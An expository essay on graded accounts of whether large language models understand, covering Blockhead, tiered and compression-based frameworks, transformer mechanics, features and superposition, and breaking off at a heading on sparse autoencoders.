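# Grades of machine understanding and the mixed mechanisms of large language models

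## What understanding means here and how a language model computes

Large language models are neural networks that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They can translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the models understand any of it. The dispute has often been over a yes-or-no question, though some researchers now prefer accounts that distinguish kinds or degrees of understanding. The best-developed of these accounts is in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025). Beckmann and Queloz draw on mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, and rank three tiers of understanding: of concepts, of facts and changing situations, and of principles. They also hold that a model usually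 runs many mechanisms of widely varying quality side by side. A mechanism here is any part of a model's computation that contributes to the output in a way one can describe.

Looking inside a model can reveal what testing misses, because two systems can give the same answers by very different means. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of measured distances. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air friction, which affects the measured distances. Where friction is negligible and the table includes every time on the test, the two can get the same score. But if the table covers only whole seconds and someone enters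 2.5, only EQUATION can give an answer, about 30.6 meters. Someone who thinks test scores constitute understanding has to favor LOOK-UP on the first test, while someone who treats scores as indirect evidence of something internal can still favor EQUATION.

### Blockhead and the deflationary view

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme version of the table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers writing down every typed conversation that fits into an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. A simple machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, stores the list. When a person types sentence A, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can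 reply sensibly to anything for an hour. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness in its replies belongs to the programmers.

Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. His argument rules out only one kind of mechanism, and he thought Martians who process information quite differently from humans could be intelligent. He admitted that he could say little about the "richness" that Blockhead lacks, but guessed that it involves abstract principles of learning and problem solving. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the evidence against Blockhead lies in its linguistic behavior and that its inner workings do not settle whether it is intelligent.

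Block's table of conversations would be too large to build. He estimated that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations for an hour of 100 sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that he needed only a logically possible machine, since his target was a claim about what intelligence is. That reply is enough for his argument, but size matters a lot for real machines because, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) stresses, the table's demands grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. No actual language model can contain such a table, so it must use a more compact method, though that method need not be intelligent. Block himself suggested that a practical imitation of an ordinary, distractible human might combine a small store of conversations with a bag of tricks.

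Skeptics see something like that combination in language models. Beckmann and Queloz describe a deflationary view on which these models only match surface statistics and understand nothing. Older language models counted word sequences, such as how often "dog" or "cat" follows "The best pet is a". On the deflationary view, today's models do the same on a vastly larger scale and at most add some heuristics, which are rules that give right answers on a limited range of inputs without capturing the general principle.

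The best reason for this view is the way engineers train the models. A model starts with random parameters. It receives a passage of text and assigns probabilities to the possible next words or word fragments. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the actual continuation a little more probable, and repeats this process billions of times. Nothing in the procedure rewards comprehension as such, and neural networks can succeed by memorizing. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) cite experiments in which networks memorized the answers to millions of randomly labeled examples, which had no underlying principle to learn. They recommend treating Blockhead as the null hypothesis and asking whether the evidence refutes it.

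The standard reply is that a training objective specifies what a model must achieve but not how. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, illustrates this with the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues' description of a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". This is true as a description of the task, but if it means that the model draws at random from a learned table, it is an empirical hypothesis about method and could be false. Millière and Buckner use the term Redescription Fallacy for drawing the second kind of conclusion from the first kind of description. It would be the same mistake to conclude that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a set of hammers that strike strings.

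Some behavioral evidence counts against the view that a language model is just a lookup table. Yetman recounts an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed a model sixty pairs of numerical color codes and color names from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colors from another part. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time. The experimenters then reassigned the names systematically, so that every pair was wrong but the relations among the colors stayed the same. Memorized pairs were now useless, but the model still scored 36%. When the names were assigned at random, it scored 13%. The scores are low, but the pattern is much easier to explain by some grasp of how the colors are arranged than by stored pairs.

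A skeptic can fall back on the claim that a language model does approximate retrieval. A translation program might sort English words by their two-letter sequences and store *chaton* as the French for "kitten". Given the new word "kitty", it would find three shared sequences and correctly return *chaton*, so a table with fuzzy matching can handle new inputs. Yetman answers that such a program already represents features of its input. That is fair, but the features may be very poor. The same program would translate "mitten" as *chaton*, because "mitten" shares more letter pairs with "kitten" than "kitty" does. Many mechanisms are more general than a bare table but less general than a rule, and many of these are heuristics.

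The reply doesn't make the training task irrelevant. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) uses next-word prediction to explain features of models' behavior, partly to guard against anthropomorphism. Developers also usually add further training, for example by rewarding the kinds of answers that human raters prefer, so "only next-token prediction" no longer describes how most chatbots are trained. Neither fact shows which mechanisms a given model ended up with.

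### Understanding as seeing connections

A table isn't enough for understanding because, according to many philosophers, understanding consists in "seeing connections," as Wittgenstein put it. Jonathan Kvanvig speaks of grasping the explanatory and conceptual links among pieces of information, and Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, of grasping or "seeing" how the parts of the world systematically relate to one another. Beckmann and Queloz build on this tradition, using "understanding" to mean grasping how the parts of a subject relate, as opposed to holding separate facts about it.

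Knowledge differs from understanding in that a person can know a single fact in isolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of someone who knows that it is raining, having just looked, but knows nothing about why it rains or when it will stop. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. On Grimm's account, she has a kind of mental map of what depends on what, and can vary one element and trace the consequences.

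LOOK-UP has no such map. Its table may list 4.9 meters for one second and 19.6 for two, but nothing in it connects the entries. EQUATION connects them explicitly, through the rule that doubling the time quadruples the distance. Adding a million rows to the table would add more facts but still leave out that rule. This conception of understanding lends itself to grading because connections can vary in number and depth.

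Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa deny that understanding takes any special mental ability. Sullivan argues that even to know that a traffic light is red, a person must be able to track the color as it changes. If they are right, the psychological gap between knowing and understanding is narrower than the mechanic's case suggests. A connected body of facts would still differ from a pile of unrelated ones, and that difference is the one that matters for comparing mechanisms. Words like "seeing" may also suggest conscious experience, which Chen and colleagues treat as a requirement that theorists can add to an account of understanding or leave out.

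### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of one; GPT-4's software, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model converts each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this changing vector the token's residual stream.

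Two kinds of component add to each token's stream. One kind, the attention head, moves information between tokens. A head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for that token and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head adds to the current token's stream. In this way, the model can use "water", "mud" and "fish" earlier in a sentence to represent "bank" as a riverbank. Each layer has several heads, which work at the same time and can respond to different things.

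Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information within one token's stream. An MLP expands the stream's vector, suppresses the weaker values, compresses the result to the original length and adds it back to the stream. For example, once attention has brought "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together in one stream, an MLP can combine them into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

Because of attention, a model trained to predict the next token can learn to compute a good deal more than that token requires. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) examines why this happens. A prediction error late in a text produces corrections that pass back through attention to the computations at earlier tokens, so training can reward an early computation for its later usefulness. In one toy task, the first half of each sequence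 was random, and the second half drew on whichever tokens had most often followed the token "A". To succeed, a two-layer model had to register during the first half which tokens came right after an "A", even though this didn't help it predict the next random token. When the researchers blocked the backward corrections through attention, the models couldn't learn the task.

After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a score, or logit, and a standard function (the softmax) converts the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too. In lightly adapted notation, *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives it as

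$$\text{logit}(w) = x_0 \cdot u_w + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a_l \cdot u_w + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l \cdot u_w$$

Here $u_w$ is the vector for candidate token $w$, $x_0$ is the initial vector of the current token, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are what attention and the MLP add in layer $l$ of $L$. Models also rescale the stream before this step, which makes the decomposition approximate. Researchers can use it to calculate how much each component directly raises or lowers the score of a given token, a method called direct logit attribution. This method misses indirect effects, where a component matters because later components use its output.

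In an invented example, the text so far is "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San". One attention head, which completes familiar phrases, adds 2 to the logit of "Francisco". An MLP that links the bridge to its location adds 3, and a third component adds 1 to the logit of "Diego". The totals are 5 for "Francisco" and 1 for "Diego", and the softmax turns this gap of 4 into odds of about 55 to 1 in favor of "Francisco". The stock phrase and the stored fact both contribute to the same answer in the same pass, and neither has to be selected over the other. The architecture doesn't require contributions to be of the same kind or quality, so it allows parallel mechanisms, which are distinct mechanisms that act on the same input and have their effects combined in one stream. Experiments are needed to show whether real models work this way.

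### Reading a model and changing it

Interpretability researchers have a small vocabulary for what they find. A feature is a direction in the space of a model's internal vectors that represents an entity or property, such as furriness or the Golden Gate Bridge; the further a vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is active. A circuit is a subnetwork of components that together carry out a definable computation. To look for a feature, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input and tries to predict the property from them. (Sparse autoencoders, another tool, search for features without a list of properties to start from.)

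A successful probe shows that information about the property is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the printing works. An expert could recover both, but a person navigating by the map uses only the information about the streets. Chen and colleagues likewise worry that the right internal structure matters little for understanding if it doesn't affect what the system does.

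So researchers intervene on the model through ablation or steering. In ablation, they remove a component or blank out its contribution and see what the model can no longer do. In steering, they amplify a feature and see how the output changes. Beckmann and Queloz discuss an experiment in which researchers held a Golden Gate Bridge feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model had answered that it had none before the change, but afterward it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

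A feature found with a probe may merely accompany whatever drives the answer. An intervention changes the feature alone and keeps the input fixed, so any change in the output must come from the feature. The kind of change also helps show what the feature represents. If amplifying the feature had produced gibberish, the feature would still have been a cause of the output, but there would have been little reason to say it represented a bridge.

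Interventions can also give misleading results. Setting a feature to ten times its maximum takes the model far outside normal operation, so the effect shows what the feature can do more clearly than what it ordinarily does. Ablation can mislead when mechanisms work in parallel. Removing the MLP in the San Francisco example leaves "Francisco" as the top answer, 2 to 1, because of the familiar phrase. An experimenter who looked only at the top answer would conclude that the stored fact had played no part. Only removing the attention head as well changes the answer to "Diego".

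## Frameworks that grade machine understanding

Ablation and steering can show how a model arrives at an answer, but judging how much understanding is involved also requires a scale. Philosophers have proposed several for people. Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, allow for a minimum that someone must reach to understand a thing at all, and for better understanding above that minimum. They draw on Christoph Kelp, who holds that a person understands a phenomenon maximally when her knowledge of it is complete and fully connected. Someone might explain a cannonball's fall by Newton's law of gravitation, and also by the conservation of energy, without realizing that the second explanation can be derived from Newton's law. On Kelp's view, she understands the fall less well than someone who also knows how the two explanations fit together.

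Kelp's scale measures knowledge, which philosophers usually take to require beliefs. Chen and colleagues point out that it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs. Most frameworks for machines instead grade something easier to find in a program, such as its internal structure or performance.

### Three tiers

Beckmann and Queloz grade mechanisms by what they connect.

| Tier | What the model connects | Structure inside the model | Example |
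|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual understanding | Many descriptions of one thing, and the properties that define it | A feature (a direction in the model's internal vector space) | The phrase "the colored bridge in SF" and a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge activate the same feature |
| State-of-the-world understanding | Separate concepts, joined into facts that happen to be true | Learned weights that link features, or an internal model that the network updates as a situation changes | Marie Curie was a physicist; a disc on this square of the board is now mine |
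| Principled understanding | Many facts that fall under one rule | A circuit that computes the answer for a whole class of inputs | Addition on a clock face |

These tiers are the top part of a longer hierarchy. Below them are recitation of memorized text, statistics about word sequences and shallow heuristics, none of which Beckmann and Queloz count as understanding.

The boundary between concepts and facts is the least clear. It rests on an old distinction between what is true by definition and what happens to be true. A cat is a mammal because of what "cat" means, but Marie Curie need not have become a physicist. Philosophers disagree about how sharp this distinction is. Language models raise a further problem, because Beckmann and Queloz describe the MLP layers as recalling both kinds of connection in the same way, with one active feature activating others through learned weights. The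 difference between "cats are mammals" and "Curie was a physicist" therefore lies much more in what the model has learned than in how it computes. Keeping track of a changing situation is a more distinctive computation, because the model has to revise its representation while it reads.

Besides a certain type of structure, the top tier requires a mechanism to be general and to unify facts that would otherwise be separate. Beckmann and Queloz describe a circuit that continues repeated sequences, so that a model which has read "Michael Jordan" once will complete "Michael" with "Jordan" later in the same text. The circuit works for any sequence, even random tokens, but they don't count it as principled understanding because it doesn't connect any facts.

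### Whether the tiers form a ladder

Beckmann and Queloz describe the tiers as hierarchical, with factual understanding building on conceptual understanding. That seems right, since a model can hardly link Marie Curie to physics without representing both.

It is much less clear that principled understanding needs the tiers below it. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a tiny transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained only to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 55 + 71, the sum is 126 and the answer is 13. The network learned a general procedure that works even for pairs it had never seen. Beckmann and Queloz argue that it meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding.

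This network seems to have no state-of-the-world understanding. Sums couldn't have turned out differently, so it has no contingent facts to learn, and nothing in its world changes. Conceptual understanding is also hard to find, because the network receives each number in only one form, as its own token, and so has no varied descriptions to bring together.

The network arguably does have features, since it represents each number by directions in its internal space. It also gives the same answer to 113 different pairs of numbers, which looks a bit like recognizing one thing under many descriptions. But it groups the pairs by doing the addition, so the grouping can't be a concept that it needed beforehand. The network memorized sums before it found the procedure, but this doesn't show that it moved up through the tiers during training, because a store of memorized sums belongs below all three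 tiers and training later removed it.

So the adding network is a counterexample if each tier is supposed to require the one below, but not if the tiers only rank how much a mechanism brings together, from descriptions of a thing up to whole bodies of fact. The second reading fits how Beckmann and Queloz want people to use the hierarchy. They recommend asking which mechanisms carry out a particular task in a particular model, rather than where language models as a class belong. But this reading also means that a very narrow system can reach the highest tier, as the adding network does even though it can only add.

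### Understanding as compression

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, offers a scale without tiers. He defines what he calls systematic understanding, which is a relation between a system and some property of a target. The system understands the property insofar as it meets four conditions:

- Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
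- This internal model tracks the property without memorizing it.
- Stable "bridge principles" connect the terms of the model to the target.
- The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

One of his examples is a physics student who wants to know how many barium-137m nuclei will be left in a sample after a given time. Her model is the equation dN/dt = −λN, in which the rate of decay is proportional to the number of nuclei remaining. The bridge principles identify t with time in the laboratory, N with the expected number of nuclei, and λ with a constant she calculates from the measured half-life. She can then calculate the expected number for any time. The model is idealized, since real decay is random, but it only has to be good enough for her purpose.

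For a neural network, the bridge principles include the rules that turn the world into inputs and scores into answers. Freeborn therefore treats the whole working pipeline as the system that understands. A probe that a researcher trains afterward can provide evidence about what the network represents, but it doesn't help the network meet the fourth condition, because it isn't part of the pipeline.

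Freeborn isn't entirely strict about this. In one experiment, he trained a small network on 262,144 points in and around a doughnut-shaped surface, called a torus. The network learned to predict the value of a formula that equals zero on the surface. The surface implied by its predictions had exactly one hole, although the training data had no explicit information about holes, and Freeborn concludes that the network has some understanding of the torus's topology. But a separate program extracted the surface and computed the number of holes. He counts that program as part of the system, but in a footnote he describes the extraction step as the human investigator's tool. Without the program, the network would contain the information but couldn't derive the number of holes from it.

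To make "without memorizing it" precise, Freeborn uses the idea of minimum description length. A hypothesis H compresses the data D if

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D)$$

where L is a length in bits. L(D) is the cost of simply listing the data, L(H) is the cost of stating the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the cost of filling in whatever the hypothesis leaves open.

Addition modulo 113 is a convenient example. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. Each answer is one of 113 possibilities, so it takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits. Listing all the answers in a fixed order takes about 87,100 bits. Suppose a short rule takes 500 bits to write down.

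| Hypothesis | L(H) | L(D \| H) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table of every answer | 87,100 | 0 | 87,100 |
| Ordinary addition, plus a list of the answers it gets wrong | 500 | 43,200 | 43,700 |
| Addition with remainder | 500 | 0 | 500 |

The table fails the test because it is exactly as long as the data. Ordinary addition is a heuristic here because it gives the right answer only for the 6,441 pairs whose sum is below 113. The other 6,328 answers, about half the total, still have to be listed, whereas the full rule covers every pair.

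Freeborn trained his own version of the network on 60% of the pairs. A table of those answers would take about 52,200 bits and would grow with every new pair, while the rule would stay at 500 bits for any number of pairs. He counts a model as memorizing when its length grows with the amount of data instead of depending on the complexity of the underlying regularity.

The test is harder to apply to a real network than to a written rule. The network that Freeborn describes has roughly 400,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, they take up about 13 million bits, around 150 times the size of the table. Judged by raw size, the network would fail badly even after it had learned the rule. But L(H) is supposed to be the length of the shortest possible code for the hypothesis. There is no general method for finding that code, so in practice researchers have to rely on indirect signs of compression, such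 as whether the network answers correctly for pairs it never saw.

### Why compression isn't enough

A system can pass the description-length test by finding the wrong pattern. Suppose nearly all the cows in a set of animal photographs are standing on grass. The rule "green background means cow" is very short and leaves only a few labels to correct, so a classifier that learned it would compress the data well but still fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

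Freeborn therefore adds a robustness test. The investigator changes things that should not affect the property, such as the background or the lighting, and checks that the prediction stays about the same. A system understands more as it compresses the stable regularities of its target further and stays reliable under a wider range of changes.

Freeborn accepts that the choice of which changes should make no difference depends on the investigator's interests. His degrees of understanding are also hard to turn into a single ranking, because he gives no rule for comparing a system that compresses more with one that holds up under more kinds of change.

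His main example of the scale comes from the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of Mars very accurately and could predict new ones by interpolating, which Freeborn counts as some understanding, though very little. Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Newton showed that elliptical orbits follow from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Gauss explained that a force might weaken this way because a field that spreads evenly from a point in three-dimensional space naturally does so.

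Freeborn distinguishes two ways to understand a property, which helps to explain this sequence. Structural understanding requires the relations in the internal model to match the relevant ones in the target. The student's decay equation gives her structural understanding. Reductive understanding requires deriving the property from something more fundamental. The student would have it if she could derive the decay equation from the structure of the nucleus. What counts as more fundamental depends on where one starts. Kepler's ellipse is a reduction of Brahe's list of angles, and Newton's law is a reduction of the ellipse. Freeborn leaves open whether reductive understanding is always the more demanding of the two.

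Compression accounts well for Kepler's advance over Brahe but not so well for Newton's advance over Kepler. If Mars is the only target, Newton's law barely shortens the description, because one still has to specify the orbit's size, shape and orientation. The law shortens the description much more when the target also includes moons, comets and cannonballs. The whole sequence therefore counts as progress in compression only if the target grows. If the target stays fixed, Newton's advance has to be reductive.

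Freeborn also reran the first part of this history with neural networks, using some of Brahe's observations of Mars. One system learned the planet's two sky coordinates directly, as curves over time. It reproduced the observations and could interpolate between them, but it contained no orbit. The other system had to explain the same observations by an elliptical orbit, and it arrived at an eccentricity of about 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093, and a period of 687 days. This is much nearer to what Kepler achieved, but Freeborn had supplied the ellipse himself and the system only had to find the numbers. He admits it is debatable how much of the understanding belongs to the network.

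His conditions apply to neural networks in general. For language models, he thinks one has to ask separately whether they understand language and whether that gives them any understanding of the world that the language describes. (He expects the understanding of deep learning systems to be patchy, a hypothesis he calls fractured understanding.)

### What has to be specified before ranking anything

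Chen and colleagues set out the choices people make, often without noticing, when they say that a system S understands a target T. S could be a trained model, the same model with access to the internet, or the model together with the person who writes its prompts. T could be the meanings of English words or the rules of English syntax. Two people who disagree about whether "GPT-4 understands English" may have different systems or targets in mind. Chen and colleagues don't propose their own scale of understanding.

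They may also have different accounts of understanding. On a model-based account, understanding consists in what a system has inside, such as representations and algorithms. On an ability-based account, it consists in what the system can do. The same system can therefore understand on one account but not on the other. Chen and colleagues mention a system trained on taxi routes. It predicted routes well, but the street map implied by its predictions contained streets that couldn't exist.

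Ability-based accounts judge understanding by what a system can do, which anyone can test. But a test has a finite number of questions, and an ability extends beyond them. If EQUATION (the program that computes how far an object falls as ½gt²) does well on falls in a vacuum, it might understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. More tests can narrow this down but can't settle it, which is one reason people who care about abilities end up looking inside systems.

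Either account can include further requirements, such as one about causal history. An image classifier may sort certain pictures into "class 949", which is a class of strawberries because the people who labeled the training pictures were looking at pictures of strawberries. Or suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient named Alex. Another Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone who thinks the therapist understands only the first Alex is relying on history, because nothing in the therapist's current state or abilities distinguishes the two.

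The other possible requirement is experience. A mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that her daughter hasn't experienced it, even if she uses the word correctly. Chen and colleagues think experience is most plausibly required for understanding other people. Even there, it might only be a means of acquiring the right internal model, in which case the model would constitute the understanding.

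What "deeper" means depends on these choices:

- **Model-based:** a deeper model contains more basic principles. Newton's laws are deeper than Kepler's because one can derive Kepler's from them.
- **Ability-based:** deeper understanding is better or broader performance, for example on unfamiliar kinds of question.
- **Causal history:** more numerous, direct or accurate connections to the target count as deeper. A system that has received both pictures and descriptions of strawberries does better here than one that has received only descriptions.
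- **Experience:** depth is a matter of how rich or intense the experience is, so it helps to have tasted a strawberry.

A change to a system can raise it on one of these scales and lower it on another. For example, training on computer-generated data can improve a model's performance, but it weakens the model's connection to the real world.

### Ranking LOOK-UP and EQUATION

The grades given to the falling-object programs depend heavily on the framework. On the test where air friction matters, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

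Within Chen and colleagues' framework, LOOK-UP ranks higher if understanding is defined as the score on that test. EQUATION ranks higher on an ability-based account that counts performance on times missing from the table, and on a model-based account, because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time. The programs' causal histories complicate the comparison. LOOK-UP's entries come from real measurements, which include the effects of friction, so it might have some narrow understanding of objects falling on Earth, though hardly of gravity. The origin of EQUATION's formula is not stated. Requiring experience doesn't distinguish the two programs.

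EQUATION ranks above LOOK-UP on Freeborn's scale despite its lower test score. Suppose the test has 100 questions and each distance takes 10 bits to write down, so listing all the answers takes 1,000 bits. LOOK-UP's 83 correct entries take 830 bits and the 17 missing answers take another 170, so it saves nothing. EQUATION's formula might take 100 bits, correcting its 24 wrong answers takes 240, and identifying which answers are wrong takes about 80. The total is 420 bits, less than half the length of the list.

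But Freeborn also requires the model to be adequate for its purpose. A formula that ignores the air is useless for designing a parachute, so for that purpose EQUATION wouldn't count as understanding falls through air at all. It could still understand falls in a vacuum.

LOOK-UP could estimate values between its entries by averaging the neighboring ones, without learning any physics. For 2.5 seconds, it could average the entries for 2 and 3 seconds, which are 19.6 and 44.1 meters, to get about 31.9 meters. The formula gives 30.6. This would put LOOK-UP in roughly the same position as Brahe.

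Beckmann and Queloz designed their tiers for learned mechanisms, but the two programs are fairly easy to place. LOOK-UP belongs below all the tiers, with Blockhead. EQUATION has the structure of the top tier, since one compact procedure covers every case. Like the network that adds modulo 113, it seems to lack the lower tiers.

This matters more for EQUATION, because its formula is supposed to describe falling objects. The program multiplies half of 9.8 by the square of its input. If someone entered a speed in meters per second instead of a time, it would return the kinetic energy, in joules, of a 9.8-kilogram object. Nothing in the arithmetic connects it to falling. Freeborn's bridge principles or a requirement of causal history could supply that connection. In a language model, it would have to come partly from features that represent objects, distances and times. So although principles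 in general don't require concepts, a model probably needs something like the lower tiers to apply a principle about the physical world to the right things.

### Meaning and question answering

In *Understanding AI*, Lyre (2024) grades what philosophers call semantic grounding, which is whether a system's words have meaning for it. He argues that grounding comes in degrees and has three dimensions. Functional grounding depends on the role words play in the system's own processing, social grounding on the system's place in a community of speakers, and causal grounding on contact with the things the words refer to. He thinks language models have decent functional grounding, weak social grounding and only indirect causal grounding, and concludes that they understand, in an elementary sense, the language they generate.

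Lyre produces a profile with no overall score. This suits the subject, because it isn't obvious what one would learn by adding up the dimensions. A newborn baby has plenty of causal contact with the world but hardly any command of language, while a text-only model is nearly the reverse. The causal dimension overlaps with Chen and colleagues' requirement of causal history, which can also be met to varying degrees. By grading causal contact, Lyre can give a language model some credit for indirect contact with the world through text that people wrote.

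Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, reject the attempt to look inside. They belong to the tradition of philosophical pragmatism, in which a concept's meaning lies entirely in its practical consequences. If a system answers questions as someone who understands would, they see nothing further to ask. They define a subject by a set of questions, the probability of each question coming up, and a rule that scores answers from 0 to 1. A system understands the subject if it meets two conditions:

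$$\text{average score} \geq PG \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{score} = 0) \leq RID$$

PG is a passing grade, such as 0.7. RID is a tiny allowance for ridiculous answers, such as 0.001. "I don't know" can be a good answer to an open research question, but it is a ridiculous answer to "What is 1 + 1?"

This definition is pass or fail, although one could make a scale from it by raising the thresholds or widening the subject. Its most useful part is the allowance for ridiculous answers. People forgive human experts for occasional mistakes, but a ridiculous answer makes them doubt that the experts understood even their correct answers.

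Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculate that about 1,000 random questions are often enough to estimate a system's average score. Showing that the system rarely gives ridiculous answers takes more. If the allowed rate of ridiculous answers is 0.00052, 1,000 questions without one don't establish with 95% confidence that the system stays within that rate, but 10,000 do. At \$10 for a person to assess each answer, the 10,000-question test costs \$100,000, and someone has to repeat it whenever the model changes.

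Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest that explanations can reduce the amount of testing needed. A student who states the procedure for multiplication has in effect answered a great many multiplication questions. This works only if the system actually used the procedure it gives and would use it every time, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that they assume both. These are large assumptions for language models, and checking them still requires examining the models' mechanisms. Leyton-Brown and Shoham also accept a lookup in a precise table as an explanation, so what Freeborn counts as memorization counts in a system's favor in their framework.

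The results for LOOK-UP and EQUATION depend on how wrong answers are scored. Both are above a passing grade of 0.7. But if every wrong answer scores 0, both fail, because their error rates, 17% and 24%, far exceed the allowance. If near misses earn partial credit, EQUATION might pass, because ignoring friction often makes its answers only a little too large. LOOK-UP's result would depend on whether it reports that it has no answer or prints nonsense when a time is missing from the table. So even a purely behavioral definition can favor EQUATION if the scoring reflects how bad the mistakes are as well as how many there are.

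Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that the language models of 2024 didn't understand any nontrivial subject. Such a verdict applies only to the models of its time. Developers can change it for later models by making them more reliable, even if no one learns how they work.

### Kind, amount and breadth

Behind these frameworks are three quantities that a grade can measure. One is the kind of structure that produces the answers, which is what the tiers rank. Another is how far that structure compresses the facts it covers. The last is breadth of performance, i.e. how wide a range of questions the system answers well. (Causal history and experience are further requirements that someone may add to any of them.)

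Structure, compression and breadth often go together, because a general rule is usually shorter than a table and covers more cases. But each can be high while another is low. The network that adds modulo 113 has the highest kind of structure and compresses its subject almost perfectly, but it has almost no breadth. Blockhead can converse sensibly about anything for an hour but compresses nothing. The classifier that looks for grass compresses its data a great deal using only a heuristic. Evidence about one quantity is therefore weak evidence about the others, and a system with almost any kind of structure can get a high test score.

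Kind of structure is also the hardest of the three to assign to a whole system. Ordinary addition with a list of exceptions answers all 12,769 questions correctly and takes half as many bits as the full table. But it uses a general procedure for some pairs and memorized answers for the rest, so it doesn't belong to any single tier. A reader can use the tiers to grade the procedure and the list separately, but grading the whole system also requires a rule for combining them.

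## Concepts: one internal representation for many descriptions

In Beckmann and Queloz's first tier, conceptual understanding, one internal representation unites many descriptions of the same thing. One text may call the Golden Gate Bridge "San Francisco's most famous landmark", another may mention an orange suspension bridge in California, and a third may describe it in Greek. The characters alone don't show that these descriptions refer to the same thing. But connecting them helps a model predict text, because much of the same information is useful for predicting what follows each description.

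Suppose a model encounters 50 descriptions of the bridge and can use 200 facts about it to predict the next words. Linking each description to each fact would take 10,000 connections. If every description instead activates one shared representation that links to each fact, 250 connections are enough. With a shared representation, a fact learned from English text can also help the model respond to a Korean prompt.

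A model must also tell things apart to predict text well. Different words follow descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge and the Brooklyn Bridge, so a model that confuses the two bridges makes more errors. As Beckmann and Queloz point out, a model won't learn a distinction that never improves its predictions. It therefore groups things in ways that help it predict text, and some of these groups may not match any human concept.

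### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models store features as directions. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, recounts early evidence from Mikolov and colleagues. They took a language model's vector for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman" and got a vector close to the one for "queen".

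To find how strongly a feature is active, one projects the activation vector x onto the feature's direction d, which has length 1:

$$\text{strength} = x \cdot d$$

If x is (3, 4) and d is (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. For a property like redness, a higher number can mean the thing described is redder. Nothing can be more or less the Golden Gate Bridge, so for that feature the number is better understood as how strongly the text makes the concept of the bridge affect the prediction.

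### More features than dimensions

If a layer's vectors have only two entries, at most two directions can be at right angles to each other. The layer could use (1, 0) for the Golden Gate Bridge and (0, 1) for cooking. A third direction for chess, such as (0.6, 0.8), would have to overlap with at least one of them. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

Superposition causes interference between features. A text that is only about chess, at strength 5, produces the vector (3, 4). Projecting this vector onto the bridge direction gives 3, and projecting it onto the cooking direction gives 4, although the text mentions neither. If the next step in the computation ignores everything below 4.5, only chess remains, so the overlap does no harm. But a text about both chess and the bridge, each at strength 5, produces (8, 4), and projecting this onto the chess or bridge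 direction gives 8 instead of 5. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

Real models have thousands of dimensions, which makes the problem much smaller. The number of directions that can be nearly at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If two features have directions 88 degrees apart, one at strength 5 adds only about 0.17 to the other.

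Superposition is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. It would also mean that researchers can't find features by examining neurons one at a time.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

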